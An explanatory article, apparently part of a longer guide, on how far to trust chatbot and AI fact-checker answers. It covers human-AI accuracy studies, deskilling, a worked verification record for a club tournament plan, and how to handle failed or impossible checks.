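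Dividing the work between the fact-checker and people gave the best results. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the researchers kept its confident verdicts and settled the rest by a majority vote of people who had seen evidence. They chose the cut-off for "confident" using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. In a later round, when many participants had more experience, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, made it worse.

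### When to trust your own doubt

People sometimes add little to a model's judgement. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents and deception. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using confidence scores to choose between the human and model answers gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone.

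Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the increase came from questions the model had answered correctly. Accuracy did not improve significantly on the questions it had got wrong.

These people probably lacked the knowledge to overrule the model. In the experiment with articles about animals, the people who caught the most errors could compare each answer with the article or paragraphs from it. A user who doubts a verdict therefore has good reason to open the source, but doubt alone is not a good reason to reject the verdict.

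### Whether people lose the skill

Someone who always relies on an AI checker may get worse at spotting errors without it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, looked for this effect over four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated. They discussed each one with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged it again. They then judged new items alone. The analysis includes 67 of the 105 people who started.

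Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. The chatbot was unusually reliable because the researchers had removed six of the original 55 items after their system misjudged them. Accuracy on the new items, which people judged straight after using the chatbot, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this drop came from fabricated items.

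The 15.3-point fall is the difference between scores at the ends of two sessions, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a fall from performance before the study started. The better measure of lasting skill is how people did at the start of each session, before they talked to the chatbot. That score fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and the plausible range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

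Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall may partly reflect tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, so it can't rule out boredom or harder items as partial causes. It is good evidence that people did not learn to detect fake news from these conversations, but it only weakly supports the claim that the conversations damaged a skill they already had.

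People may not notice whether they are getting better or worse. MIT News reports that about a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better. Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, recommends chatbots that ask guiding questions instead of giving answers. People whose conversations included more such questions did better alone afterwards, but they had also done better beforehand, so the questions may not have been the cause.

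A common suggestion is to commit to your own answer before you see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. In their own study, it did not teach people to spot fakes, even though participants judged every item before discussing it. A user who wants to stay in practice probably has to make some checks entirely without AI.

### A verification record

The table-tennis committee would have been less likely to misunderstand "verified" if the secretary had given them a short record of what she checked. Its first lines should be the ones that matter most for the decision:

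> The minimum number of rounds, the script and the hall's capacity were checked, but the forecast of 160 spectators and whether the hall is big enough were not.

The details can follow in a table.

| | Rounds | Script | Hall | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | If each pair of 12 teams meets once and no team plays twice in a round, there are at least 11 rounds | For each even number of teams from 4 to 20, every pair meets once, no team plays twice in a round, and there is one round fewer than there are teams | The hall holds at most 200 people | About 160 spectators will come to the final round |
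| Who wrote it | A chatbot; a maths teacher compared it with the question | The secretary, before she saw the script | The secretary, from the chatbot's answer | The chatbot |
| Checker and version | Lean 4.32.2, official kernel | Python 3.14 and the secretary's counting program | The secretary read the council's page on 5 October 2026 | None |
| Assumptions | Lean's three standard axioms | The counting program is correct | The page is up to date | None stated |
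| Result | Proved | Passed for all 9 sizes | Supported | Not checked |
| What was not checked | Whether the club has time for 11 rounds | Odd numbers of teams; whether the hall has six tables | Whether the 200 includes players | Whether 160 is realistic |

The exact statement comes first because the verdict applies only to that wording. The first column proves a minimum but doesn't show that 11 rounds are enough. The script's output for 12 teams shows that they are enough if the hall has six tables. With only four tables, the 66 matches would take at least 17 rounds.

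Naming who wrote the statement or the tests helps readers judge whether the statement is faithful to the question and shows whether the chatbot wrote the tests for its own script. The version matters because faults are found later. A reader who learns that Lean's kernel had a serious bug until 28 July 2026 can see that this proof used the corrected release. For a more surprising theorem, the secretary should also record whether the proof passed comparator, Lean's strictest standard check.

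A report should keep "proved", "passed", "supported" and "not checked" separate. A single score, such as "three out of four claims verified", would hide that the unverified claim decides whether the hall is big enough. It would also give a mathematical proof the same weight as an undated web page.

The last row is the hardest to fill in, because people can't list possibilities they haven't thought of. The secretary might not have thought of the players either. She can still make omissions easier to spot by working backwards from the conclusion. "The hall is big enough" depends on how many people will be there and how many the hall can hold. Anyone who lists the people will probably remember the players.

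This claim doesn't need a formal proof. Twelve teams make 66 pairs, and only six pairs can play at once, so a committee member can confirm the minimum by dividing 66 by six. The record could give that calculation, since a short certificate that readers can check is better than the name of a tool they have to trust.

None of the experiments tested a record like this, and a long one might go unread. For a casual question, the two lines at the top are enough. The full table is worth the effort when someone else will rely on the result, or when the user will need to know months later what the check covered.

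### When a check fails or is impossible

A check can fail even when the claim is true. The formal statement may lack a condition, the test may expect the wrong result, or the source may be out of date. The user should find out which part failed before changing the answer. If the secretary's script fails for seven teams but works for every even number from 4 to 20, she can narrow the claim to even numbers. The narrower claim covers her league of 12, but it would not cover the 11 teams left if one dropped out.

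Asking the chatbot for new versions until one passes raises the chance of accepting a wrong answer. If a checker passes 30% of wrong answers, and the chatbot makes three independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The record should therefore include the number of attempts, and users should check the version that passes with a test that wasn't used during the revisions.

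A checker should report an inconclusive result as "not checked" and note what it tried. "Lean found no proof in 30 seconds" and "the council's website gives no capacity" are more useful than "unsure", which readers may take as mild support. The next step is often to ask someone who knows. The hall's manager can probably say in a minute whether the limit of 200 includes players, but would struggle to answer "Is this plan all right?"

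Experts make mistakes too, so an important decision justifies asking several people separately. In the study of Gemini's sentences, individual members of the public were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several was right 80.6% of the time. Voting helps less if the voters talk first or all rely on the same source.

No checker can confirm the forecast of 160 spectators before the final round. The club can look up attendance at earlier finals, which would show whether 160 is plausible. It can also change the plan so that the forecast matters less. If the limit includes players, selling no more than 152 tickets keeps the total within 200, however many people want to come. If the club would rather not turn anyone away, it can book a larger hall with a low cancellation fee and decide whether to keep it once it knows how tickets are selling.

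Larger decisions can often be split in the same way. A company that can't check whether a drug target is promising can pay for a small study before it commits to a full trial. The study may be misleading, but the company can still stop afterwards.

Some decisions can't be reversed or split up. Someone who has picked a mushroom and can't find an expert to identify it should not eat it, however good the chatbot's description is, because throwing it away means losing only one meal.

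Not acting on an answer means carrying on as if the chatbot had never given it, which can still require action. For example, if a chatbot tells a patient that a prescribed medicine is unnecessary, and the patient can't check this, it is usually safer to keep taking the medicine as prescribed until a doctor or pharmacist can answer. A patient with signs of a serious reaction should get medical help immediately, because waiting is dangerous too.
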